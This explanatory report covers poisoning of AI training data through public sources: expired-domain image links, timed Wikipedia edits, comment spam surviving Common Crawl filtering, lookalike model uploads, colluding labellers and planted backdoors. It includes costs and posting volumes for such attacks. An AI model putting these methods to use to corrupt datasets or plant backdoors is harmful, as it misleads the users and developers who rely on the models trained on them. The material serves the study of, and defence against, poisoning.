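# Poisoned training data from public databases: how it reaches AI services and what it does to economies, politics and public trust

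## What data poisoning is and why public databases are exposed to it

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data so that the model works worse or behaves as the attacker wants. A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Spam filters are such models, and so are the large language models behind chatbots. Many of the examples come from public databases, which are open to outside readers and often to outside contributors. These include Wikipedia, archives of web pages, sites where developers share models and datasets, and official registers. Someone who plants a false record in such a database may change what an AI service later tells its users without tampering with the service itself.

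The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack in computer security to 2006. Governments have since taken an interest because AI systems are now used in public administration, infrastructure and finance. Researchers have poisoned many models in laboratories, but few attacks on working services have been documented, and much of what experts write about damage to whole societies is projection. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) calls poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", yet also describes attacks on the training of deployed language models as largely theoretical.

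### How a model learns from records

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting its numbers, called parameters. The training program feeds in an example, measures how far the model's output is from the answer recorded in the example, and changes the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this for all the examples, usually many times. The procedure does not check whether the recorded answers are true.

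A language model writes a reply one word at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to each word that might come next, given the words before it, and chooses one. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) notes that large models have billions of parameters and learn mainly from text on the web. If many pages repeat a claim, training raises the probability of the words that state it.

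Developers build such a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, mostly collected from the web. Post-training then turns it into an assistant or an agent, using less data that is more carefully chosen. NIST illustrates the sequence with InstructGPT, an early assistant model from OpenAI. In post-training, its developers first trained it on example answers to sample requests. They then collected human judgements of which of several answers was better, trained a second model to predict those judgements, and adjusted the assistant towards answers that the second model scored highly. A company that wants the assistant for a particular task, such as sorting insurance claims, can train it further on its own data, which is called fine-tuning. Engineers also use that term for the first step of post-training.

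In retrieval, the service responds to a user's question by searching the web or a document store, adding what it finds to the question, and having the model answer from that material. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A false page can therefore make an answer wrong soon after it goes online, but the harm ends once the service stops finding the page. If the model was trained on a false page, correcting the page does not remove its effect on the parameters.

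### One false record

A very small model is enough to show the effect. Take three records, each pairing an input x with a result y: (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3). The model is a straight line through the origin, y = wx, and its only parameter is the slope w. The method of least squares chooses the slope that makes the sum of the squared errors, Σ(y − wx)², as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives

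w = Σxy / Σx²

For the three unpoisoned records, the top of the fraction is 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 and the bottom is also 14, so the slope is 1. The line passes through every point.

Now an attacker adds the false record (3,0). It adds 3 × 0 = 0 to the top of the fraction and 3² = 9 to the bottom, so the slope falls to 14/23, about 0.61. The prediction at x = 3 drops from 3 to about 1.83.

The program made no mistake in the calculation. Over the four records, the new slope has a total squared error of about 5.5, while the true slope has an error of 9, so a program that minimises error must choose the wrong line. The position of the false record also mattered, because points far from the origin affect the slope more. A false record at (1,0) would have lowered the slope only to 14/15, about 0.93. The small number of honest records mattered too. With a thousand copies of each honest record, the attacker's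 original record would have left the slope above 0.999. Experiments are needed to show whether a large volume of data protects a large language model in the same way.

### Where poisoning ends and other failures begin

NIST sorts attacks on machine learning first by when they happen. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or changes some of the training records, which corrupts the model during training. In model poisoning, a related attack, the attacker alters the model's parameters directly, for instance in a model that other people will download.

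Other attackers leave the model and its training data alone and manipulate the inputs it receives once it is in use, which specialists call evasion. Researchers have altered stop signs so that image-recognition systems read them as speed-limit signs. Fraudsters have tried to fool identity checks to claim unemployment benefits. NIST reports that the face-recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 such attempts in the second half of 2020, involving masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people.

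Retrieval makes this distinction harder to draw. Hershkovitz counts manipulation of the sources that a service looks up as a form of poisoning. NIST classifies attacks through such sources separately because they act on a model that has already been trained. NIST's narrower usage is clearer, though a single false page can mislead both today's answers through retrieval and a later model through training.

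Unlike poisoning, data theft takes information out of the system. By questioning a model, an attacker may work out whether a particular patient's record was in the training data, or recover parts of that data. This breach of privacy can happen while the model still answers other users correctly.

Honest error is the hardest to tell apart from poisoning. Language models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, a fault known as hallucination. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats hallucination as mainly a reliability problem with no active attacker behind it, and lists noisy and biased training data among its causes. A clerk who added the record (3,0) by mistake would have shifted the line in the example exactly as far as the attacker did. The two cases differ in intent, which a record seldom reveals. Intent may not matter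 to the person who receives the wrong answer, but it matters to whoever has to defend the database, because accidental errors tend to scatter and partly cancel out, while an attacker can place a record where it has the most effect and try again if a filter catches it.

### What attackers want from a poisoned model

The crudest poisoning attacks aim to make a model worse in general. Security specialists call these availability attacks because a system too unreliable to use is effectively unavailable. In a 2008 experiment that NIST describes, researchers poisoned a spam filter with junk messages full of words common in ordinary mail, and the filter began to block legitimate messages. Damage this broad is the easiest kind to notice because it usually shows up in routine accuracy tests.

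A more careful attacker wants the model to be wrong on one chosen subject, perhaps a medicine or a politician, and right about everything else. If a test of a thousand questions includes one on that subject, the attack lowers the model's score by a tenth of a percentage point. The straight line could not contain such an isolated error, because changing its slope changes every prediction except the one at the origin. A model with billions of parameters can be wrong on one subject without its answers on others changing. NIST calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against".

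The third aim is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when a certain input, the trigger, is present. NIST credits the first such attack to BadNets, a 2017 experiment on image classifiers. The researchers added a small visual mark to some of the training images and changed the labels on those images to one they chose. The classifier learned to associate the mark with the false label and then misclassified images that carried the mark. This type of backdoor is harder to carry out than other poisoning because the trigger also has to reach the finished model. But it is very hard to find, because a tester who does not know the trigger will most likely see the model working normally.

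### Why developers use data that strangers can change

Large general-purpose models work best when trained on very large datasets, so scraping text from a wide range of public sources has become common, according to NIST. Hershkovitz notes that developers also often use public datasets, or gather material from the internet, because they lack the resources to produce their own. Sadeddine and colleagues list news agencies, companies, government agencies, bloggers and Wikipedia contributors among those who write this material.

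Buying text from known publishers is only a partial alternative to collecting it from the open web. Sadeddine and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's agreement with the publisher News Corp is worth $250 million over five years. They consider it inconceivable, for the moment, that every blog owner, small newspaper and government agency could sign such a contract with every developer. No other source matches the breadth of the open web.

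Nobody can read all the text collected to train a large AI model. If a training set held a trillion words, a person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need almost 23,000 years to finish it. Checking the facts would take even longer, because verifying a population figure or a drug dose means finding a second source, which may itself have copied the first.

Developers therefore rely on automatic filters and on whatever checking the source has already done. Wikipedia does a lot of checking, and Hershkovitz acknowledges that its tools work well against obvious vandalism. They work less well against fluent, plausible edits that gradually shift the framing of a subject across several pages, and volunteers cannot examine millions of edits by hand. The developer's own cleaning can also hide tampering, because removing duplicates and standardising formats may remove the irregularities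 that would have revealed it. Developers do not usually publish full details of their training data, so someone who discovers a false page often cannot find out which models were trained on it.

A database can be compromised by a break-in, as when an intruder takes over the server that hosts a dataset and replaces its files. It can also be compromised by someone who opens an account, follows the site's procedures and enters something false. Hershkovitz stresses that this second kind of poisoner has no need to breach any code or network. A break-in may leave traces that a security team knows how to look for, such as a stolen password or a file changed without authorisation. But a false edit made with a valid account looks like every other contribution, and its only fault is that it is untrue. An official register that accepts filings from the public without checking them has the same weakness,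 however well its operators guard the server.

### From worm signatures to Tay

People manipulated shared sources long before language models learned from them. Hershkovitz mentions link farms (networks of pages built to raise a site's search ranking) and ideological editing campaigns on Wikipedia. These were aimed at search engines and human readers, whereas the 2006 attack in computer security was aimed at a learning program, Polygraph. Polygraph analysed suspicious network traffic to derive signatures, the patterns by which defenders could recognise a computer worm. Researchers fed it traffic containing fake patterns, and it produced misleading signatures. In both this attack and the spam-filter experiment two years later, the attackers had the advantage of knowing the algorithm, the training data and the model.

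Attackers later targeted live services. NIST reports several large campaigns in which they sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter to let malicious messages through. In another case, somebody submitted many slightly different samples of one family of ransomware, software that locks files and demands payment, through a popular virus-sharing platform. The aim was to make VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious files, misclassify that family.

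The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and designed to learn the conversational habits of 18-to-24-year-olds. O'Reilly's book chapter *Chatbots Breaking Bad* recounts that within hours a post on the forum 4chan urged users to flood the bot with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Tay soon denied the Holocaust and insulted a prominent game developer, as Ingram (2016) reported in *Fortune* the next day. Microsoft took it down after less than 24 hours, according to NIST, and by Hershkovitz's count it had sent more than 96,000 tweets.

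NIST lists Microsoft's chatbot Tay as the first real-world poisoning attack, though people outside Microsoft may be unable to confirm that it was one. Microsoft's first statement suggested that learning was involved: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." But according to O'Reilly, users also exploited a built-in "repeat after me" feature, and a bot can repeat a sentence without learning from it. Microsoft later spoke of a coordinated attack on a vulnerability, which it never described. It is still unknown how much of the abuse came from changed parameters and how much from simple repetition.

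Tay also differed from today's large language models by learning from live conversation. The Gmail filter and VirusTotal similarly learned from a continuing stream of new submissions, and NIST traces all three incidents to this practice of updating a system after release. The attackers could talk to Tay, watch the result and adjust, and Microsoft could see the damage the same day. Developers pretrain large language models on a fixed copy of collected data, so an attacker has to get the false record into the source before the copy is made, and may wait months to learn whether it had any effect.

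## How false records get into public databases and datasets

Most early research on data poisoning, hundreds of papers in all, assumed that an attacker could alter a training set and examined how much damage would follow and whether anyone would notice. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined how an attacker would get the altered records in. It covered ten popular image datasets and the copies of Wikipedia that developers use for training, and concluded that a person with little money or skill could have poisoned either. Both attacks exploit something that developers trust without checking. Cruder routes into training data do the same, but they differ in what the attacker must control and how much they cost.

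### Expired web addresses

The LAION-5B dataset lists the web addresses of five billion images, each with a caption. It doesn't include the images themselves, because they would take up several hundred terabytes and whoever compiles them may have no right to republish them. Developers who want the images download them from the original websites.

The list stays the same after publication, but the websites it points to can change. A site's holder rents its domain name, the part of a web address that identifies the site. If the holder stops paying, anyone else can rent the name and decide what the old addresses serve. Suppose a list pairs the caption "a ripe apple" with a picture on a gardening site that has since closed. The list's maintainer saw an apple in 2021, but a developer who downloads the dataset in 2023 gets whatever the domain's new holder has put there, still with the caption "a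 ripe apple". Carlini and colleagues named this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the developer see different things at the same address. The attacker can change the picture but can't rewrite the caption or add an entry. The attack works because developers assume that an address still serves what the maintainer saw.

At July 2023 prices, 60 dollars a year would have rented enough expired domains to control at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two lists of several hundred million images each. In LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images. These would be the cheapest images, whatever their captions, but an attacker with a particular aim needs images with particular captions. Carlini and colleagues simulated such an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M and limited it to domains worth up to 1,000 dollars. They picked ten false labels, replaced 1,000 images for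 each, and trained an image-recognition model on the result. The model gave a chosen picture the false label for 60% of the targets.

Older lists are easier to poison because more of their domains have expired. In PubFig, a 2010 collection of celebrity faces, 6.48% of the images were on expired domains, compared with 0.29% in the English part of LAION-5B, which came out in 2022. COYO-700M already contained some expired domains when it appeared on 30 August 2022, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it. The researchers found that same day that under 1,000 dollars would buy control of 0.1% of its images.

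Split-view poisoning reaches only people who download the images after the domain has changed hands. To find out how many people were still downloading the datasets, the researchers rented six expired domains from each one and logged the requests. They counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains, and if at least half of its requests there were for those images. By this strict count, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. In the talk *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, Carlini (2023) told anyone who had recently downloaded one of the datasets, "you have trusted me not to poison you." The researchers had answered every request with an error message.

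The researchers also looked for signs that somebody had already used the method, searching for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, they found one such domain, owned by a speculator whose server returned an advertisement in place of every picture. They found none in LAION-400M, but they inspected only a few thousand of the more than four million domains in it that had at least one altered image.

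The researchers warned the maintainers of all ten datasets. The maintainers of six, including LAION-400M but not COYO-700M, then published checksums, which are short codes computed from the original images that let a downloader detect a substitute. The most popular download program, img2dataset, added an option to verify images against these checksums. The check is optional partly because it also rejects images that a legitimate website has only resized. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no checksums.

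Some image datasets are still published as lists of web addresses. DataComp CommonPool, which its makers intended as a follow-up to LAION-5B, is one of them, according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025). In 2024, LAION published a revised edition of LAION-5B with 5.5 billion links, after removing 2,236 over suspected child abuse material. Researchers were still downloading DataComp images with img2dataset in April 2026, according to *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026). Some dataset makers have stopped relying on links. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a collection that stores its own copies of the images, partly because other people can change what a link leads to.

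### Edits that outlive their correction

A false sentence on Wikipedia can get into training data even if volunteers delete it within minutes, as they often do with obvious vandalism. Language models usually learn from downloaded copies rather than from the live site. Wikipedia forbids automated programs from scraping the site and instead publishes copies of the whole encyclopedia at intervals for developers. The copying program records each article as it stands when the program reaches it, including any false sentence there at that moment. A volunteer may delete the sentence from the live page ten minutes later, but nobody goes back to correct the copy.

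Carlini and colleagues called this frontrunning poisoning because the copying program saves the attacker's edit just before moderators can remove it. The attacker doesn't need to buy anything, only to edit a page, which almost anyone can do, and to predict roughly when the program will copy it. Wikipedia's regular copying procedure made that prediction possible in 2023. Developers who use the copies assume that volunteers have already checked their contents.

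A false edit ends up in the copy if it meets two conditions: it must arrive before the copying program does, and it must still be there when the program comes. Averaged over all articles, the share an attacker could capture is

captured share = average of [P(edit arrives in time) × P(nobody has reverted it yet)]

Editing an article earlier makes the edit more likely to be in place before the copy is made, but gives volunteers longer to find it. The researchers estimated how quickly volunteers revert edits from 18 months of Wikipedia's public edit history, in which about a third of reversions took more than an hour. Without making any edits themselves, they calculated that an attacker who best balanced the two risks could get false edits into 6.5% of the articles in a copy of the English Wikipedia.

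This estimate is cautious in assuming that the attacker tries each article only once and in resolving uncertainty about the copying times in the defenders' favour. But it leaves out the bans and limits on rapid editing that would probably stop anyone who tried to change hundreds of thousands of articles. Those measures are much less likely to stop someone who wants to falsify one article about one medicine, and that person can try again at the next copy.

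Later accounts have made the finding sound firmer than it was. In 2025 the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain published joint guidance, *AI Data Security*. It fairly describes both attacks as "viable threats", but adds that industry analysis had "demonstrated" that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia. Hershkovitz gives the figure as 6% to 7% of Wikipedia's tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes, and writes of measurable contamination of major training sets. The original figure is an estimate of the share of articles, not tokens, and the researchers did not contaminate any data.

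Carlini and colleagues repeated the calculation for 35 other language editions of Wikipedia and found 22 of them easier to poison than the English one. The estimated share of articles that could be poisoned ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The researchers attribute the greater exposure mainly to how the editions are copied. A small edition takes less time to copy and changes less between copies, so an attacker can better predict when the program will reach a given article. Larger editions such as the Spanish and Italian were about as exposed as the English. The very low estimates for some small editions, including Slovak and Slovenian, may not mean that those editions are safer. They have so few edits that the researchers could not tell precisely when the program had copied each article, and their cautious method produced a low figure as a result.

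Poisoning a smaller Wikipedia edition may also do more damage, because developers have less other text in its language. Google trained the multilingual version of BERT, an early language model, entirely on Wikipedia text in 104 languages.

Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. The copying has since changed, though apparently for other reasons. According to *Publish Dumps 2* (2026), a public task record from January 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation decided to release copies from a new export system because the new files are more stable, and to publish once a month instead of twice. The old system still produces the file of current articles that many users rely on. Monthly copies give an attacker fewer chances in a year, but a false edit that gets into one also stays in the latest copy for longer. The 6.5% estimate therefore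 reflects Wikipedia's arrangements around 2022 and may be too high or too low for today's.

### Comments and other text on the open web

Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent collection of training text. Nearly all the rest comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of pages copied from across the web. Many of those pages let strangers add text, such as comments under a news article. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an attacker could use this to get text into a language model's training data.

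The attacker in Graf and colleagues' study has an ordinary internet connection and software that posts comments automatically. The attacker has no access to the developer's systems and does not know which pages a crawler (a program that copies web pages) will visit, so the attack depends on posting in many places. The aim might be to make a future model repeat a claim, recommend a product or give useless answers on a subject. The cost is mostly the labour and computing needed to post on that scale. Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 archived pages and found comment systems on 3.4% of them. They counted all of these as open to attack, although some comment systems require people to log in before posting.

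This route works because developers treat a page as the work of whoever runs the site. Their filters generally judge the whole document without separating the owner's words from a visitor's, so a careful article can help a false comment beneath it pass the filter. Graf and colleagues estimated that a small share of such comments would survive into a finished training set. To avoid harming real websites, they replaced existing comments in archived pages with their own text instead of posting it. Spam filters and moderators therefore had no chance to delete the text, but they would delete some of the comments in a real campaign.

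Advertisements also put outsiders' words on other people's pages, but the researchers found that ads don't work for this attack. Ad systems load an ad's main content in a way that keeps it out of the text crawlers extract.

Some site owners who object to AI companies taking their text run tools that deliberately feed junk to crawlers. One of these tools, Nepenthes, traps a crawler in a maze of generated pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found 53 pages from one such maze in Common Crawl's archives from 2025, and one of them in FineWeb, a public training corpus. The time recorded in FineWeb matched the archive's record to the second, so both came from the same visit by the crawler. The case shows that text made to frustrate AI crawlers has reached a training corpus outside the laboratory, though a single page in a corpus of that size is very unlikely to change a model noticeably.

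Collections gathered from the whole web are also the hardest to check. Wikipedia has moderators who look for bad edits, and the maintainer of an image list has seen the original pictures. The NSA points out that a web crawl has no trusted curator and no earlier approved version for a developer to compare it with. If a page changes completely between two crawls, an attacker may have hijacked it, or its owner may have redesigned it.

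### Uploads to sharing sites

Many developers start from datasets and trained models that others have uploaded to sharing sites such as Hugging Face. An attacker needs an account on such a site and a file that people will want to download. Opening an account usually costs little or nothing. The file costs more to prepare, because a poisoned model that performs badly will not attract many users.

Hershkovitz describes uploads that attract users with names almost identical to those of well-known models, such as "GPT-J-unofficial", which resembles GPT-J, a freely available language model. A developer who trusts the name without checking who uploaded the file may fine-tune the wrong model and pass its planted behaviour on to a new product. Hershkovitz's main example is PoisonGPT, a public demonstration of a tampered language model. The study describes it in one place as a case of poisoned training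 data and in another as tampering with a pretrained model. The second description is more accurate because the demonstrators edited the parameters of an existing model, which is model poisoning in NIST's terms. PoisonGPT shows how a lookalike upload could spread false information, but it did not involve any false training records.

Attackers can also put an altered model under a genuine model's name, either by breaking into the server that stores the genuine one or by changing its link on a wiki page that lists models. Companies that pay for their data or training are exposed too. A broker could sell the same skewed dataset to many customers, and a cloud service hired to train a model could change the data. Hershkovitz raises these as risks and names no broker or cloud service that has done either. Even with a contract, the buyer has to trust the supplier, because buyers usually cannot inspect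 everything a supplier has done.

### Insiders and paid labellers

An employee or contractor with permission to change a training set can directly falsify a few chosen records. An outside attacker would have to place, bribe or coerce such a person, and the cost of doing so is hard to estimate. Checks made at download miss these changes, which happen later. The NSA therefore advises organisations to protect data against insiders from the moment they take it in. The programs that clean and reformat the data need the same protection, because someone who alters one of them can use it to add records after the data has been inspected.

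Hershkovitz projects that insider threats could also come from intelligence officers placed in foreign laboratories, and from AI agents that gather and select data within a company, if an attacker takes them over.

Developers have less control over paid labellers. Many training sets need people to mark what an image shows or whether a comment is abusive, and companies hire large numbers of workers for this through online marketplaces. A worker who wants to corrupt the data can label most items correctly and falsify a chosen few. To guard against mistakes, a company may give each item to several workers and accept the majority's answer, but this relies on wrong answers being independent of one another.

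Suppose that 5% of a large pool of workers are conspiring, and that the company assigns each item to three workers at random. The conspirators win the vote when at least two of the three are theirs, and the probability of that is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007

The dishonest workers would control fewer than one item in a hundred, and could not choose which. But if workers can pick their own items, two who agree to label the same picture will always outvote the honest third worker. Hershkovitz notes that malicious workers on some platforms can choose what they label. How work is assigned may therefore matter as much as the number of dishonest workers.

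Nobody knows how common deliberate sabotage by labellers is. Hershkovitz cites a study by Ahler and colleagues in which 25% to 35% of responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, looked suspicious or unreliable. Most of this may be carelessness or an attempt to get paid for little work. Hershkovitz infers from the study and from research on false labels that a coordinated 3% to 5% of annotators could systematically alter a model. That is a plausible guess, but Ahler and colleagues measured the quality of responses and did not test an attack.

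### The database's own keeper

The attackers described so far have to get past or deceive the institution that runs the database. The institution itself can change any record using only staff time, and can issue a new checksum with the new file. Its users trust it to record the changes it makes.

In early 2025, US health agencies changed many of their public datasets without recording the changes. *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government* (Freilich and Kesselheim, 2025), an article in *The Lancet*, describes a dataset about veterans in which officials replaced the word "gender" with "sex" that March. On 1 May, the dataset's change log was still empty. The same substitution appeared in datasets from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on tobacco use, deaths from stroke, and nutrition.

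To see how widespread this was, the two researchers compared federal datasets with older versions from web archives, as The Journalist's Resource's *Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows* explains. *July 3 Article in the Lancet* (2025), a post on a forum for users of federal data, quotes the results. Of 232 datasets, 114 had been substantially altered, and in 106 of those "gender" had been changed to "sex". Only 15 of the 114 had a log entry or other sign of the change.

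The CDC removed 203 datasets, 13% of those it had online, between 21 January and 11 February 2025, according to *Disappearing Data at the U.S. Federal Government*, an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. One dataset, which researchers use to study heart disease deaths by county, went offline on 31 January and came back ten days later with "gender" replaced by "sex".

Replacing one word in a heading can change what the figures mean. If a survey asked people about their gender and the column is now labelled "sex", the new heading misdescribes the data, even though the figures haven't changed. Other datasets may have used the two words loosely from the start, so the new heading may be no less accurate than the old one. Without a log of changes, a user cannot easily tell which datasets now have the wrong heading.

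The evidence does not suggest that these changes were meant to mislead an AI model. The agencies did not explain them, but Freilich and Kesselheim think they may have been an attempt to comply with a presidential directive to remove messages that promote "gender ideology". If so, the edits were deliberate, but their purpose was unrelated to machine learning, so they do not fit the definition of data poisoning. A government that did want to mislead a model could, however, alter data in the same way. A developer who first downloaded all 114 datasets in April 2025 would have received the altered versions from the official source, with no indication for 99 of them that anything had changed.

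## How much poisoned text survives collection and filtering

Developers discard most of what crawlers collect, including much of the false text, so a false comment posted under an article may never reach a training set. Common Crawl has published each round of its web copying, called a crawl, since 2008, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe building Dolma 3 from 104 of these crawls. They started with 252.6 billion page copies and kept 9.7 billion, less than 4%.

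Graf and colleagues developed HALFLIFE, a method for following false text through this cleaning, which earlier research on poisoning had not done. It estimates the inclusion probability, the chance that a false text planted on the web ends up in a finished training set.

### The HALFLIFE calculation

The method multiplies three chances:

inclusion probability = P(page can be posted to) × P(text is captured, if posted) × P(text passes the filters, if captured)

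Each chance after the first is calculated only from pages that passed the previous stage. Multiplying the chances is therefore correct even if the stages are related, for instance if pages with many comments are also more likely to fail the filters.

The researchers scanned archived pages and put the chance of finding somewhere to post at 3.4%. To measure how often a posted comment would be captured, they ran pages with substituted comments through Resiliparse, a program that removes menus and formatting code and keeps the readable text. The substituted comments averaged 37.5 words, including a question and its answer. The false comment came through in 71.9% of cases.

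The pages then went through three filters from Dolma 3. The first uses simple rules to block listed addresses and drop pages that are too short, too long, too repetitive or too full of symbols. The second keeps only pages in English. The third uses a small model, trained on examples such as explanations and chatbot conversations, to score each page's quality, and drops pages that score below the cut-off for their topic. Removing repeated pages (deduplication) made no difference in this test. The table tracks 100,000 crawled pages through all the stages.

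| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| False comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Page passes the simple rules | 28.8% | 704 |
| Page passes the language filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

Together, the three filters let through 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471, or about 5.5%. The whole product is

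0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the measured stages do not produce that figure.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than the 0.067% of Dolma 3's documents that come from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks. The comparison is loose, because 0.13% is a share of crawled pages and 0.067% is a share of the documents left after cleaning. Deduplication alone cut Dolma 3's web pages by 75%. False comments would reach 0.13% of crawled pages only if somebody posted under every page that has comments, which would mean about 8.6 billion page copies in the crawls behind Dolma 3. The 0.13% is the share of crawled pages that are exposed, and any real campaign would use only a small part of them.

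A small part may be enough. Graf and colleagues use a target of 250 documents, which Souly and colleagues had found sufficient to plant a backdoor. Dividing the target by the inclusion probability gives

250 / 0.00134 ≈ 186,000

attempted posts on pages picked at random from the crawl. Most of these attempts would end immediately, because 96.6% of the pages have no comments. An attacker whose software skipped those pages would post only about 6,300 comments.

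The 186,000 attempts would yield 250 documents on average. If each attempt succeeded or failed independently, the total would typically vary by about 16 either way, and roughly half of such campaigns would fall short of 250. About 212,000 attempts would raise the chance of reaching 250 to 98%. But the attempts are not independent, because a spam filter that recognises one comment will probably recognise thousands of similar ones, and a developer who strips comments from every page removes them all. The total could therefore be close to zero or well above 250.

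### Why the filters do not single out false text

The filters removed almost 95% of the pages whose false comments had survived extraction, but mostly for reasons unrelated to those comments. When Graf and colleagues left the original comments in place, 7.2% of pages passed, compared with 5.5% with false comments, a difference they do not consider significant. They also had a language model revise false comments over several rounds, using feedback on which earlier versions had survived, but survival did not rise significantly. Both results suggest that a page's chances of passing depend mainly on its site and its main article.

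Text that is false throughout can also pass through filters. *Anti-AI in the Wild* tested filters on the output of Poison Fountain, a service that generates text and program code with deliberate errors for website owners to feed to AI crawlers. Three members of the research team checked a sample of 322 documents and found defects, such as invented facts or broken logic, in 68% of them. The researchers then ran the text through the published cleaning procedures used to produce three datasets. DCLM-baseline's procedure kept 0.1% of the text, FineWeb's kept 13.0%, and C4's kept 50.8%.

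Most of the text that the stricter procedures rejected failed a single rule, which requires most words on a page to contain a letter. That rule removed genuine technical documentation at an even higher rate, so the low figures do not show that the procedures detected the errors. DCLM-baseline's quality classifier, applied on its own, kept 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl.

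Filters removed an even smaller share of poisoned program code. Those built for StarCoder2, a code-writing model, kept 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code taken from the sharing site GitHub. Among the code samples the researchers had checked by hand, 66.5% were defective before filtering and 65.2% afterwards. The test assumed that somebody would upload the poisoned code to public repositories, because StarCoder2's developers drew on those and not on web pages.

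These filters check the form of a document, so they can't distinguish a well-written falsehood from the truth. They still make an attack harder because they discard a large share of all documents, but an attacker can make up for that by posting more.

### Advertisements and machine rewriting

If any one of the three chances is close to zero, so is their product, which is why advertisements fail as a route into training data. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found that 92.9% were empty placeholders and none held a text advertisement. A visitor's browser fills the slots when the page opens, but Common Crawl saves the page without running the programs that fill them.

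Some other crawlers do run those programs, so the researchers reopened 10,000 pages with one that does. About three quarters of the slots now held an advertisement, but in a separate frame that the crawler could not read as part of the page. Only 5.6% contained readable text, and all of it was Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code, not text from an advertiser.

Some developers add a further obstacle to poisoned text by having a language model rewrite untidy web pages into cleaner prose before training on them. The cleaning procedure in *ReScraper* (2026), for example, rewrites 30% of pages, trims 19%, deletes 25% and leaves 27% unchanged.

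Graf and colleagues tested how much poison that has already passed the filters survives rewriting. They planted four kinds of text in about 250 to 300 pages each and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rephrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Random characters, meant to make a future model answer with gibberish, survived on only 1.2% of pages. Text meant to make a model repeat its instructions survived on 1.0%. In the backdoor for harmful requests, 70.0% of the harmful answers survived but only 6.7% of the triggers did, so most of the surviving answers had lost the trigger meant to set them off.

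False claims in ordinary prose survived much more often. The researchers planted statements that one company or product was better than a rival, and 65.3% of the rewritten pages still made the claim. A rewriting model removes text that looks out of place, and these sentences didn't look out of place. Nearly half of the pages that kept the claim no longer presented it as a question and answer, which may make it harder for a later check to detect.

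If a developer rewrote every page and the same rate held, the chance of such a claim being included would fall from 0.13% to about 0.09%. The attacker would then need about 286,000 attempts to get 250 documents included, instead of 186,000. Rewriting therefore works well against crude sabotage but only weakly against propaganda.

### How far the estimate holds

Graf and colleagues tested posting comments only on their own installations of WordPress, the publishing software behind 85.2% of the pages with comments in a larger count they made. A WordPress site's owner can require approval for every comment, or only for comments from people who have never had one approved. Many sites also block automated posting in ways that an archived page doesn't show. If these defences stopped nine comments in ten, the attacker would have to submit about 63,000 comments instead of 6,300.

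In the larger count, 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, let people post without an account. If these pages are as likely as the others to pass the later stages, an attacker who used only them would have an inclusion probability of about 0.03% and would need about 820,000 attempts. The attacker would still post only about 6,300 comments, because the additional attempts would all be on pages where the attacker posts nothing.

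Timing also matters. The researchers sampled pages that Common Crawl had already copied, so their estimate assumes that the crawler returns after the comment is posted. It may not return, or it may return after a moderator has deleted the comment. Deduplication can also remove a comment that the crawler captured. When Ettinger and colleagues found nearly identical pages in different crawls, they kept the most recent, so a later, clean copy could replace one with a false comment, or vice versa.

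The inclusion probability doesn't reflect that a model may train on some documents more often than others. For Dolma 3, Ettinger and colleagues left out pages with low quality scores and repeated those with the highest scores up to seven times. A false comment under a highly rated article could therefore have more influence than a count of 250 documents suggests.

All the percentages come from one open procedure, Dolma 3's, and another procedure could give very different ones. The choice of program for extracting text from web pages is alone enough to change which pages survive. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the same crawled pages through three extraction programs and applied identical filters. Only 39% of the pages that survived did so with more than one program. One of the three, Trafilatura, is designed to keep comments as well as the main text,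 while another, jusText, is designed to keep mainly full sentences.

Developers also adjust the filters to suit their own purposes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers drew on 245 billion pages from Common Crawl and other suppliers. They found that the usual cut-offs for rule-based filters removed a lot of good technical text, and they trained their own classifiers to select pages.

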